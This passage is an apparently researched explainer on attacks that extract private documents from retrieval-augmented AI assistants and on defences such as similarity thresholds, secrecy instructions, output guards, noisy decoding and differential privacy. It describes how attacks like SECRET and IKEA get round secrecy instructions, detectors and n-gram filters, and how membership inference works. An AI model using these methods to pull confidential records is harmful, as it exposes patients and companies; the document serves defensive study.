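The threshold cut the score of the strongest attack, DGEA, by more than half, but IKEA's score rose. A threshold also reduces the number of chunks in the score's denominator, so the score can rise even if IKEA steals no more documents.

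Suppose IKEA fetches 1,000 chunks without a threshold, and 245 of them are distinct documents, for a score of 24.5%. If a threshold removes 400 of the chunks, most of them repeats, and leaves 188 distinct documents among the remaining 600, the score rises to 31.3%, although the attacker has 57 fewer documents. The score rises whenever the threshold removes a larger share of the chunks (here 40%) than of the distinct documents (here 23%).

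The same arithmetic can make a defence look weaker than it is. The published table gives only ratios, so the counts in this example are invented. If DGEA fetches 609 distinct documents in 1,000 chunks, and the threshold leaves only 200 chunks, a score of 24% means 48 distinct documents. The attacker gets 92% fewer documents, but the score falls by only 61%, from 60.9% to 24%.

IKEA's score may also have risen because the attack chooses subjects according to the answers it gets, so a threshold that changes the answers also changes the later questions. The threshold does not always raise the score. In further tests on medical collections in Chinese and Vietnamese, IKEA's score fell slightly under the threshold, from 15.8% to 13.7% and from 24.2% to 22.2% respectively.

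DGEA's high score depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the system. It dropped sharply when the two models differed. IKEA and CopyBreak, which use natural language, scored about the same either way. The scores are also not upper limits. With no defence in place, IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 35.5% when Qi and colleagues made each new question differ from the earlier ones.

### Choosing a threshold

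The threshold works against questions that have little to do with the collection. DGEA's questions typically had a similarity of about 0.2 to the chunks they fetched, while IKEA's and CopyBreak's had about 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed much of what DGEA fetched but left most of what the other two did. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack scored close to zero, presumably because the search returned almost nothing. Ordinary users also lost relevant documents, and this loss grew steeply between 0.3 and 0.7.

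Zeng and colleagues had already found this trade-off in 2024. They set a maximum distance between question and document, and low maximums reduced both the leakage and the quality of the answers.

Engineers can't copy a suitable similarity threshold from another system, because embedding models use the similarity scale differently. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) tested thresholds on MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, and found that the loss of retrieval quality depended on the model. With e5-large-v2, there was no loss at 0.75, a threshold at which the systems in the KDD benchmark would have been close to useless. But if a model gives almost every pair of texts a high score, a threshold of 0.75 may also remove very little of what an attacker wants.

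Even a threshold that makes the system less useful can fail against an attack whose questions stay on the collection's own subjects. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an adaptive attack called SECRET and tests it on 1,000 medical conversations. The system fetched ten conversations per question, so an attacker needed at least 100 questions to see them all. With no defence in place, SECRET recovered 25.5% to 30.4% of the conversations after 100 questions, depending on the answering model. A conversation counted only if the recovered text was nearly identical to the original.

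With a maximum distance of 0.85, SECRET still recovered 24.6%. He and colleagues estimate that this setting would also remove about half of the documents relevant to genuine questions. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of ten conversations, and the average distance between a question and its conversation was 0.857, just over the limit. Ten conversations are a small sample, but the result suggests that this limit would often prevent Calderbrook's suppliers from getting the right page of the handbook while barely hindering the competitor.

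The threshold was less effective against SECRET because the attack stays close to documents it has already recovered, where its questions match the text about as well as a real user's would. He and colleagues also tried hiding the conversations among public Wikipedia text. SECRET's recovery after 300 questions fell from 44.2%, when the public text was a fifth the size of the private collection, to 33.5%, when the two were the same size.

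A newer attack identifies the subjects a collection covers and spreads its questions across them. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, used 250 questions to recover 574 distinct chunks of medical data from a system running Llama 2. The best earlier attack recovered 445. Raising the similarity threshold reduced the leakage. Writing all 250 questions with a commercial model cost about two cents, so price is unlikely to deter attackers.

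### Why ordinary-looking questions get through

The question filter blocked most questions from five of the six attacks in the benchmark, because they openly asked the model to repeat its documents, but it did almost nothing against IKEA. A competitor using such an attack on Calderbrook's assistant would ask how cold to keep soft cheese, then how often to clean a milk tank, and so on through the handbook. Real suppliers ask the same things, so the intention shows only in the whole series of questions, and the filter checks each question separately.

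More elaborate detectors have trouble even with attacks that do ask for copies. He and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a language model trained to detect malicious instructions. It caught the versions of SECRET tuned for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but missed those tuned for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It also flagged 96.1% of a public set of complicated but harmless prompts, so a company that installed it would probably block many legitimate requests from expert users. Two other detectors caught none of the attacks.

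The secrecy instruction fails against IKEA for a similar reason. A model told not to disclose private text can refuse a request to copy a page, but it has no reason to refuse a question about soft cheese, because its job is to answer such questions from the handbook.

This also makes a successful attack hard to define. The benchmark counts a question as successful if the search fetched at least one target document and another language model rated the answer as informative. By that standard, a genuine supplier who gets a helpful answer has carried out a successful attack. IKEA's success rate under the secrecy instruction therefore partly shows that the assistant still worked.

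IKEA extracts mostly facts, with little copied wording. In the Chinese and Vietnamese tests, its answers scored 0.2% and 2.0% for word overlap with the fetched documents, while an attack that sent random tokens and asked for a copy scored 60.7% and 100%. The scoring exaggerates the difference because it compares IKEA's single answer with all the fetched documents joined together, and a short answer can't match much of a long text. Still, IKEA would work well for an attacker who wanted Calderbrook's storage temperatures but poorly for one who wanted to reprint the handbook.

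An attacker who gets facts in the model's own words also has to work out which ones came from the collection. A model asked about soft cheese may mix the handbook with what it learned in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, put the same questions to an ordinary model without the collection and looked for sentences that only the retrieval system produced. Of the private sentences in the answers, their classifier correctly identified 93.3% for a medical collection and 83.3% for one with mixed subjects. Each test began with only 30 questions, but the results suggest that mixing in general knowledge does very little to hide which sentences are private.

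### Secrecy instructions against an adaptive attacker

A model that is better at following instructions can be worse at keeping documents private. In the benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated more of the retrieved text than the smaller open models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when the attacker explicitly asked for it. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the OpenAI models being better at following instructions, including requests to copy a document. The two groups scored about the same under the IKEA attack, which makes no such request.

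The same skill ought to make a model obey the developer's secrecy instruction, so the outcome depends on which of the two conflicting instructions it follows. He and colleagues measured this with SECRET and five older attacks. The table shows the share of the 1,000 medical conversations that each attack recovered within 300 questions.

| Answering model | Best older attack, no instruction | Best older attack, with instruction | SECRET, no instruction | SECRET, with instruction |
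|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.3% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

The secrecy instruction stopped every older attack on Claude and GPT-4o mini but had almost no effect on SECRET, which adjusts its wording until the model complies. In a test against Gemini, this adjustment took fewer than 16 questions on average. A company that tested its instruction only against the older attacks could easily and wrongly conclude that its documents were safe.

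Better wording is unlikely to make secrecy instructions effective. He et al. tested four, and the SECRET attack still recovered between 28.5% and 31.3% of the conversations after 100 questions, about the same as with no instruction. Similarly, an instruction that protected the files in one custom GPT often failed in another.

Some developers train their models to rank the operator's standing instructions above a user's requests, which should help with this conflict. These experiments can't show how much it helps in current models, because the models named in the three main attack studies (Qi et al., He et al. and Lyu et al.) range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The refusal rates may therefore be badly out of date. The retrieval scores should stay accurate for longer, because they depend mostly on the search step rather than the model that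 writes the answer.

A model that always put the operator's instructions first would probably still answer IKEA's questions, because the questions don't conflict with those instructions.

### Summaries

The instruction to summarise prevented more copying than any other instruction in the benchmark. It cut the word overlap for the random-token attack from 100% to 4.2% in the Vietnamese test and from 60.7% to 36.1% in the Chinese test. The model may also return an empty answer if the question is unrelated to the fetched documents, because it has nothing relevant to summarise.

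He and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which a separate model summarised each document before it reached the answering model. SECRET then recovered no conversations word for word, but the summaries stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an embedding similarity of 0.911, where identical texts score 1. This doesn't mean that 91% of the facts survived, although a summary of the Leeds redundancy plan would almost certainly include the figure of 140 jobs.

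Summarising the documents protected them but made answers much worse for ordinary users. When GPT-5.4 compared answers written from summaries with answers written from the full documents, it judged the summary-based answers better only 19.6% of the time. Answers written from full-length rephrasings did better, winning 37.1% of comparisons, but rephrasing only reduced the share of conversations that SECRET recovered from 45.5% to 36.7%.

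Other studies found summaries less effective. Zeng and colleagues found that summarising roughly halved the leakage from attacks that searched at random, but did little against attacks seeking specific information. In the Enron emails, it increased the number of personal details that leaked, perhaps because summaries keep details such as phone numbers while cutting small talk. Lyu and colleagues found that summarising barely reduced the number of chunks ALDEN recovered.

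A company can also rewrite its whole collection in advance, so that the model has no original wording to copy. Qi and colleagues tested one such method, SAGE, and it kept answers further from the source text than either the secrecy or the summary instruction did. Because of the expense, they tested it only on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. They estimate that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days.

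The form of the rewritten text also affects how much private information leaks. When Qi and colleagues converted documents into bare statements linking two things, such as a patient and an illness, attackers got more private information from each token they fetched. Splitting the text into overlapping fixed-length chunks reduced the amount they got per token, because it broke up the content and made them fetch the same passages twice.

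## Filters on the generated text

An output guard is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The model still reads the full documents, which avoids the drop in answer quality that summarising or rewriting them first tends to cause. The server has to hold back the answer until the check is finished. SearchLeak worked partly because Copilot cleaned up its answers after the browser had already begun to display them.

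### Redacting by pattern

The simplest filter searches the output for strings that match a pattern and replaces them with a placeholder such as "[removed]". The pattern for an email address might be some characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name, and the pattern for a file path might be a slash followed by more characters.

Patterns can go wrong even with a plain file path. Suppose the rule is a slash followed by anything except a space. The path of the Leeds redundancy plan contains spaces, so the packer would see this:

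`[removed] acquisition[removed] redundancies March.docx`

Tarnside's name is gone, but she still learns about redundancies in March. A rule that allows spaces and continues to the file extension removes the whole path, but it will also delete some harmless text, such as everything from the slash in "and/or" through the name of a leave form later in the sentence.

Even this better rule catches only some of the ways an answer can identify the file:

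| What the answer contains | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| The full path | Yes |
| "Leeds redundancies March.docx" | Only with a second rule for file names |
| "A Word file in the board's Tarnside acquisition folder" | No |
| "The board's paper on spring job losses at Leeds" | No |
| "Entlassungen in Leeds im März", a German translation of the title | No |

Calderbrook could also give the program a list of its real titles. The program would then catch "Leeds redundancies March" even when the file extension is missing, but it would still miss all of the last three rows.

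Commercial products combine patterns with other methods. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a service that blocks or masks personal data. Customers can write their own patterns or use built-in machine-learning detectors that take the surrounding text into account. AWS calls the detection probabilistic, so some data will get through.

### Names, addresses and other languages

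Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, measured what pattern-based filters catch and miss. They planted one invented personal detail in each of 100 English documents. Their attacker knew a project name or case number from the document and asked for the detail in three ways. The filter's patterns matched email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers.

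None of the 60 details with a fixed format leaked in any of the five languages. The other 40 details were names and postal addresses, which have no fixed format. The table shows how many of these leaked with the pattern guard alone, and with a language model also screening each question.

| Language of the question | Pattern guard alone | With question screening |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% |
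| German | 77.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% |

With the pattern guard alone, leakage was highest in English. Searches in other languages found the right document less often, partly because machine translation had garbled more than a quarter of the project names and case numbers. The figures also include only exact copies, so they would omit a name that the model rewrote in Arabic or Chinese script.

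The system was weaker outside English because the screening blocked every English question but only 76.7% of the Swahili ones. Li and colleagues suspect that translation removed the wording that made the requests look suspicious but left enough for the system to find the document and answer. Translating the questions back into English before screening did not help.

These percentages represent few documents, since 7.5% is three and 17.5% is seven. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, also did all the translating, screening and answering. When Mistral-7B did the screening instead, it blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 questions, but the experiment included no harmless questions, so Mistral might block almost everything. If some of the Leeds packers write to the assistant in Polish, Calderbrook should test its filters with questions that Polish speakers have written in Polish.

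### The 8-gram guard, step by step

A guard can compare the answer with the protected documents instead of looking for general patterns. An n-gram is a run of n words, so an 8-gram guard looks for runs of eight words that appear in both the answer and a protected document.

1. The program normalises each protected document by, for example, putting it in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces.
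2. It stores every run of eight words. The sentence "Consultation with the 140 affected staff will open on 9 March" has eleven words and therefore four such runs.
3. When the model writes an answer, the program normalises it in the same way.
4. It looks up every run of eight words from the answer in its store.
5. It removes the words that match and releases the rest.

If a user is allowed to quote a document, the program leaves that document out of the comparison.

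Liu and colleagues showed why it matters to normalise the text before comparing it. They tested an attacker who had the model put separators into the copied text. Without a guard, this attacker copied passages from 46 documents using Qwen3-8B. A guard that compared the raw text still let through passages from 44 of them, and a guard that normalised the text first let through none.

An attacker can also collect a passage in short pieces over several replies. Over four replies, this worked for one of 39 documents with Qwen3-8B and four of 52 with Phi-4-14B. A guard that also checked earlier replies in the conversation stopped it completely.

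Changing a single word is more effective. If the model writes "Consultation with the 140 affected staff will begin on 9 March", the longest match is seven words, and the packer reads the whole sentence. The Leeds path also gets through because it has only seven words after normalisation (board, tarnside, acquisition, leeds, redundancies, march, docx). Most titles and file names are shorter than eight words. A guard that matched runs of three words would catch them, but it would also delete phrases like "as soon as" whenever a protected document contained them.

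A visible gap in an answer can leak information by confirming that the missing words appear in a document the reader is not allowed to quote.

Researchers have known about the weakness of exact matching for some years. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes how easy it was to get around a similar filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, by asking for the same material in a different style.

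### An attacker with three questions

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test of how much information gets past an 8-gram guard. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. For each one, people wrote three questions about facts in the text, which the attacker never saw. A fact counted as recovered if the replies contained the exact answer.

The four controls were a permission filter, a similarity threshold, an instruction to summarise and the 8-gram guard. All the models were open, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attacker was a program that could send three questions per document. It read each reply, including any redactions or refusals, before choosing the next question.

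Without controls, the attacker copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from 72.5% of the documents with Qwen3-8B and 67.5% with Qwen2.5-3B. These figures include encoded copies that the attacker could decode. With the guard on, both fell to 0.0%. The table shows what the attacker still learned about the 40 documents that the search found.

| Controls | Facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Source identified, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B | Source identified, Qwen2.5-3B |
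|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 25.0% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Guard | 48.3% | 42.5% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Guard and summary instruction | 39.2% | 40.0% | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| Guard and permission filter | 22.5% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| All three | 27.5% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

The guard stopped all long copying, but the attacker still got 48.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B (95% interval 36.7% to 60.8%), compared with 60.0% without it. With that model, adding the permission filter made a much bigger difference than adding the summary instruction.

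Almost all the facts the attacker recovered came from the third question. With Qwen3-8B and the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question and 5.0% after two, so a one-question test would have made the guard look nearly perfect.

The 48.3% figure may be too high for a company's private files, because a model can learn facts about Wikipedia subjects in training. In a separate check without documents, Qwen3-8B answered about a quarter of ordinary questions correctly. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. However, the scoring required exact answers and missed about half of the replies in which human readers found recovered content.

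The researchers tested the similarity threshold separately, with seven questions per document. It reduced the share of facts recovered from Qwen3-8B from 42.5% to 32.5%, but a score for how well ordinary answers covered the correct answer also fell by 11.5 points. The threshold had almost no effect on attacks on the two smaller models.

### Whether the source could still be identified

To measure identification, a program compared the attacker's reply with 96 documents and picked the closest. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

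The guard appears to have made identification easier with Qwen3-8B (25.0% to 42.5%) and harder with Qwen2.5-3B (25.0% to 15.0%). With 40 documents, the intervals are wide and overlap, so neither change is strong evidence of the guard's effect. The 25.0% rate without a guard is also suspiciously low, since the attacker had copied long passages from most of the documents. Many of those copies were encoded, and the matching program probably could not read them.

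When an attacker asked for a detailed paraphrase, the program identified the source of 87.5% of Qwen3-8B's replies without the guard and 78.1% with it. For Phi-4-14B, the figure was 90.6% in both cases. The guard had little to remove because fewer than 5% of the paraphrases contained a 20-token copy. Adding the permission filter and the summary instruction reduced identification to 43.8% for Qwen3-8B and 56.2% for Phi-4-14B.

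Much of this comes from the subject rather than the wording. In another check, the program had to pick the right Wikipedia article from 96 on similar topics. It identified 77.5% of the articles from the question alone and at least 97.5% with the answer. For scientific papers, the figures were 20% and at least 40%.

The packer could not run this comparison because she has no copy of the redundancy plan. But if she has seen a list of the board's file names, an answer about job cuts at Leeds would let her pick out the plan's file name.

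### Adding noise to the next word

Other defences act while the model is generating text. A language model produces one token at a time by scoring every possible next token, converting the scores into probabilities and picking a token. If the next token of a retrieved document keeps getting the highest score, the model copies the document.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, add random noise to the scores so that the model drifts away from the source. At each step t they replace the list of scores sₜ with

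sₜ × min(1, C / ‖sₜ‖) + noise of strength σₜ

The first part shrinks the list whenever its size ‖sₜ‖ exceeds a limit C, so that no single document can change the scores by more than a fixed amount. The noise is weaker when the model is more confident about the next token. This choice is debatable because a model that is copying a document is often very confident.

The protection's effect varied a lot between collections. With the model Pythia-6.9B, attackers copied text from 167 of 750 retrieved medical conversations without protection and 107 with it. For the Enron emails, the number fell only from 117 to 110. With Llama 2, the number for the emails fell more, from 226 to 158. Adding the same noise to every token worked nearly as well as adjusting it for each token, with text copied from 112 medical conversations instead of 107.

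The paper's main result is a 52% reduction in the number of prompts that leaked text, from 264 to 127. However, Wang and colleagues report sending only 250 prompts, so 264 must be a count of something else. The counts of copied documents are safer to use.

A setting called ε controls the amount of noise, with lower values adding more. The researchers recommend 0.2. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so fluent text scores low. At the recommended setting, Llama 2's perplexity was between 6.8 and 9.4, depending on the collection. At 0.1, copying fell much further, but perplexity rose to 22.99. At 0.05 and below, nothing leaked because the output was unusable, with infinite perplexity.

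Perplexity is a poor guide to whether answers are still correct. Moderate noise improved perplexity, probably because patients' messages are less polished than a model's own prose. In the paper's sample answers, general remarks about the illness replace the patient's story, and the model could have written those remarks without any documents. General remarks would not help a supplier who asks Calderbrook's assistant how cold to keep soft cheese, because the supplier needs the exact figure from the handbook.

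The ε in this method also gives a weaker guarantee than in standard differential privacy. The amount of noise depends on the private text, so ε is calculated from the noise the system added and does not cover the worst case.

### Rewinding before a protected phrase

Backtracking lets the model write normally until it begins to reveal something. In *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) first use a language model to list the personal details in the retrieved documents. A program then checks the answer as the model writes it. If a token matches the start of a listed detail, the program lets the model write a few more tokens and checks whether the whole detail appears.

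If the answer starts to disclose a protected detail, the program goes back to where the answer began leading up to it. A language model finds this place by working backwards and classifying each short stretch of text as neutral, evasive or heading towards a disclosure, then rewrites the text from there. In the paper's example, the answer was about to call someone an "AI developer", so the method goes back to "I'll summarize her situation" and continues with "She works in the technology sector".

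Yao and colleagues tested this with 1,500 questions about medical and financial records, against an attacker model that they had trained to get past secrecy instructions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defence | Attacks that revealed at least one detail | Attacks that revealed every detail in a record | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.4% | 8.64 |
| Secrecy instruction | 74.1% | 69.9% | 8.52 |
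| Masking details in the finished answer | 33.4% | 5.5% | 8.03 |
| Backtracking | 21.3% | 4.3% | 8.34 |

Another language model rated the answers' quality. Answers generated without retrieval scored 7.17, so masking lost a fair part of the quality that the documents had added. Backtracking lost less because it produces complete sentences rather than sentences with gaps.

The larger Qwen2.5-14B revealed at least one detail in 24.3% of attacks with backtracking, compared with 35.5% with masking. However, it revealed a complete record more often with backtracking (8.6% of attacks) than with masking (5.9%).

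Both methods depend on the list of details and on exact matches. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that backtracking has trouble with subtle leaks in disguised wording. Backtracking's rewrites can also leak, since "the technology sector" is only a vaguer version of the same fact. If it changed "140 jobs at Leeds" to "a number of jobs at one of our plants", the packer would still learn that redundancies were coming.

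### Where output filters work well

Output filters are good at catching accidental leaks, because nobody is rewording the text to get past them. For example, a rule that removes anything beginning with `/Board/` would catch the stray citation marker containing `/Board/Tarnside acquisition/` that OpenAI's sample code would leave in an answer. Phone numbers and customer numbers that a model repeats without being asked are also easy to catch.

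The evidence for the 8-gram guard is stronger when people judge the results. Liu and colleagues had two people compare replies with their sources without knowing which controls were on. With the guard, the share of replies whose source the judges considered identifiable fell from 61.1% to 19.4%, and the share with close copying fell from 83.3% to 25.0%. The benefit depended on the model. With the guard on, the judges considered the source identifiable in none of the 18 replies from Qwen3-8B but in seven of the 18 from Phi-4-14B. The replies came from two kinds of prompt and apparently not from the three-question attacker, who would probably have done better.

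The guard also has very little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. Across four models, it removed text from between 7.3% and 16.7% of these answers, but the average F1 score fell by no more than 0.011.

A filter can guarantee that no quotation from the protected texts above a chosen length reaches the user, even if its spacing, punctuation or capitals differ from the original. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) store every run of 25 characters from those texts in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses a stored run. When an answer contains a long match, a language model rewrites it and the program checks it again. If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system refuses to answer.

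The tests of this method used news articles that models had learned in training, not a retrieval system. In one set, the longest overlap with an original article fell from 542 characters to 54. The models' score on factual questions about the articles barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Zhang and colleagues count the preserved facts as a success, because copyright generally protects wording and not facts. Preserving facts is also a success for Calderbrook's food-safety handbook, which suppliers are supposed to learn from but not reprint. For the redundancy plan, a fully reworded answer that kept every fact would be a complete failure, because the facts themselves are confidential.

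## Hiding whether a document is in the collection

An assistant can reveal that it holds a document without quoting or naming it. Suppose someone sends the packer at Calderbrook an anonymous typed page about redundancies at Leeds. The page could be part of the board's plan or a hoax. She asks the company assistant how many people a staff consultation at Leeds would cover and when it would open. If the assistant answers "140" and "9 March", as the page does, she can be fairly sure the page is genuine.

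Security researchers use the term membership inference for working out whether a collection contains a particular document. In the published attacks, the attacker already has the document's text. Confirming that the document is in the collection can still be damaging. If a fertility clinic's assistant searches past consultations, finding a person's record there reveals that they were a patient.

### Questions only the document could answer

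The simplest attacks ask the system outright whether a passage is in its context. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a less obvious method, the Interrogation Attack. It asks 30 yes-or-no questions about a document's contents, each worded like an ordinary enquiry. The document's score is the share of correct answers minus a penalty for each "I don't know".

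The attack was tested on four answering models and three collections of scientific and medical papers, with 1,000 documents from inside each collection and 1,000 from outside. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random document from inside the collection scores higher than a random one from outside. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a filter, flagged the attack's questions as suspicious.

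| Attack | What it asks for | AUC | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-MIA | Whether a passage is in the context | Not available (accuracy 52–81%) | 100% |
| S²-MIA | A response to half the document, to compare with the original | 0.680–0.825 | 62.6% |
| MBA | Words missing from the document | 0.710–0.909 | 92.8% |
| Interrogation Attack | Thirty facts, as yes-or-no questions | 0.927–0.995 | 1.2% |

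Even when an attack has a high AUC, the attacker may not be sure about any one document. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1% of documents outside the collection, the Interrogation Attack found between 26% and 91% of the documents in it. Its main weakness was that models could often answer its questions without the document.

Newer attacks need fewer questions. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asks five open questions and has another model check whether the document supports each statement in the answers. It reached an AUC of up to 0.991, against 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack in the same study. Naseh and colleagues had already reached 0.995 with 30 questions, so the main improvement is in cost, which fell by a factor of up to 65. GPT-4 caught only about 6% of the new questions. A detector for questions unusually close to a single stored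 document caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions.

In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) test the system with multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions that have fixed answers. The questions cover details that are hard to guess, such as numbers, dates and exact definitions, and metadata such as titles, clause numbers and versions. Removing metadata from the context would make the metadata questions harder to answer, but a detail such as the figure of 140 staff would still be in the text.

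All these attacks test whether the collection contains the facts in a document, rather than the document itself. If the head of human resources has summarised the plan in an email, the assistant could answer the packer's questions from the email even if the plan itself were missing. The packer would then wrongly conclude that the plan was in the collection, but she would still have learned about the redundancies.

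### Owners who check for their own texts

Membership inference also has a legitimate use. Calderbrook might suspect that a competitor has loaded Calderbrook's food-safety handbook into an assistant for the competitor's suppliers. It could ask the assistant questions that only its handbook answers, but storage temperatures would be a poor test because other handbooks probably give the same ones.

*WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with invented news articles. A simple test with one question per article worked perfectly when each set of facts appeared in a single article. When other articles shared the same facts, the test gave a false positive in every run of one experiment.

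Their alternative is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Before publishing the handbook, Calderbrook would have a language model rewrite each page while slightly favouring certain tokens. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which ones it favours. If the competitor's assistant retrieves these pages, some of the favoured tokens carry over into its answers. Calderbrook counts them and calculates

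z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens in all the answers, g is the number of favoured ones and γ is the share expected by chance. In the experiments γ was 25%. A hundred answers of 400 tokens contain 40,000 tokens, so about 10,000 should be favoured by chance. The test makes an accusation when z reaches 4, which here takes only about 350 more. An innocent system would reach that level about three times in 100,000.

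With 200 watermarked articles, the method correctly determined in every run whether the system held them. It needed at most 80 questions, which cost less than a dollar. It also worked when the system could not repeat any ten consecutive tokens from its documents, a rule much like the 8-gram guard. The answering models were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all now old.

The owner has to add the watermark before the text is shared, so copies of the handbook that suppliers already have are no use for this test. Someone at Calderbrook would also have to check that the rewriting had not changed any temperatures.

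### Differential privacy

Calderbrook can hide the redundancy plan's existence from the packer with a permission filter that runs before the search. Such a filter doesn't work for a hospital whose assistant answers patients from thousands of earlier consultations, because the assistant may need any of them to answer any patient. Yet no patient should learn that a particular person's consultation is in the collection.

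Differential privacy is designed for this situation. A randomised system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single document. Researchers call ε the privacy budget.

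Suppose a system without a certain patient's record would give a particular answer once in a million tries. With the record and ε = 1, it may give that answer up to 2.7 times in a million, ignoring δ. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times in a million, or 2.2%. At that rate, someone who saw the answer would have good reason to suspect that the record was there. Most of the experiments on retrieval systems use an ε of about 10.

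### Noisy voting for each answer

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, protect each answer separately. Their method, DPSparseVoteRAG, works like this with 50 voters:

1. The search fetches 50 documents, and the system gives one to each of 50 copies of the model.
2. Each copy proposes the next token of the answer. One more copy, which has no document, also proposes a token.
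3. The system counts how many of the 50 agree with the copy that has no document. It adds random noise to the count and compares it with a threshold of about 25, which is also noisy.
4. If the count is above the threshold, the system uses the token from the copy without a document. This doesn't use up any of the budget.
5. Otherwise, the 50 copies vote, the system adds noise to the result and uses the winning token. This spends part of the budget.
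6. The process repeats until the answer is complete or its budget has run out.

One document can change only one vote, and the noise is large enough to hide that change. Step 4 saves the budget for tokens that depend on the documents. A simpler version held a noisy vote on every token. In an example from Koga and colleagues, this version was asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is and ran out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a".

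With a small model, OPT 1.3B, the full method answered 57% of trivia questions correctly at ε = 10, compared with 49% for the simpler version. Across models and question sets, the full method mostly did better than a model without retrieval once ε reached 10.

These were favourable questions, because each had at least 20 relevant documents. Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer because they expected private methods to fail on them. If only one document at Calderbrook gives the figure of 140 staff, that figure gets one vote out of 50, and the head of human resources would not get her answer. The protection is meant to withhold a fact that only one document contains.

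*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of text that needs protecting. Its system writes a full answer from each document, uses a noisy test to pick the words that occur in most of the answers, then writes the final answer from those words alone. According to *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of private retrieval systems, the system does better than a model without retrieval once ε reaches about 2.

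The guarantee in both methods covers one answer. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε for separate answers add up:

ε_total ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

Zhang calculates that 100 answers at ε = 10 have a total privacy loss of at most 1,000. The factor e^1000 has 435 digits, so this bound rules out nothing of interest. The actual loss may be much smaller, but with δ = 0.0001 for each answer, even the best possible general formula lowers the bound by less than 0.0001.

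### A privacy budget for each document

Most questions use only a few of the documents in a large collection. MURAG, a method from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, therefore charges the budget to the documents and not to the system as a whole:

1. Every document starts with a budget, for example ε = 10.
2. When a question arrives, the system ignores documents that can't afford the price of one answer. It also ignores those below a fixed level of relevance.
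3. Every document that passes pays the price, even if it doesn't make the final selection.
4. The system picks the most relevant of these documents and writes the answer with a noisy vote like the one above.
5. Once a document has spent its budget, the system never uses it again.

No document can exceed its privacy budget, so the bound on total ε stays at 10 whether the system answers 100 questions or 10,000. In the main experiments, each document had enough budget to contribute to only one answer. In most cases, MURAG still answered 100 questions better than a model without retrieval. Protecting each answer separately required a total ε of more than 1,000 to perform as well.

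This works when people ask about different things. If a patient asks the same question twice, the second answer may be much worse because the relevant documents are no longer available. Zhang calculates how quickly this happens when the system can use each document only once. A document that 1% of questions would use has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions, while one that a quarter of questions would use has an even chance of being unavailable before the third. A hospital's most useful records would therefore become unavailable first, and a hostile user could speed this up by repeatedly asking about the same illness.

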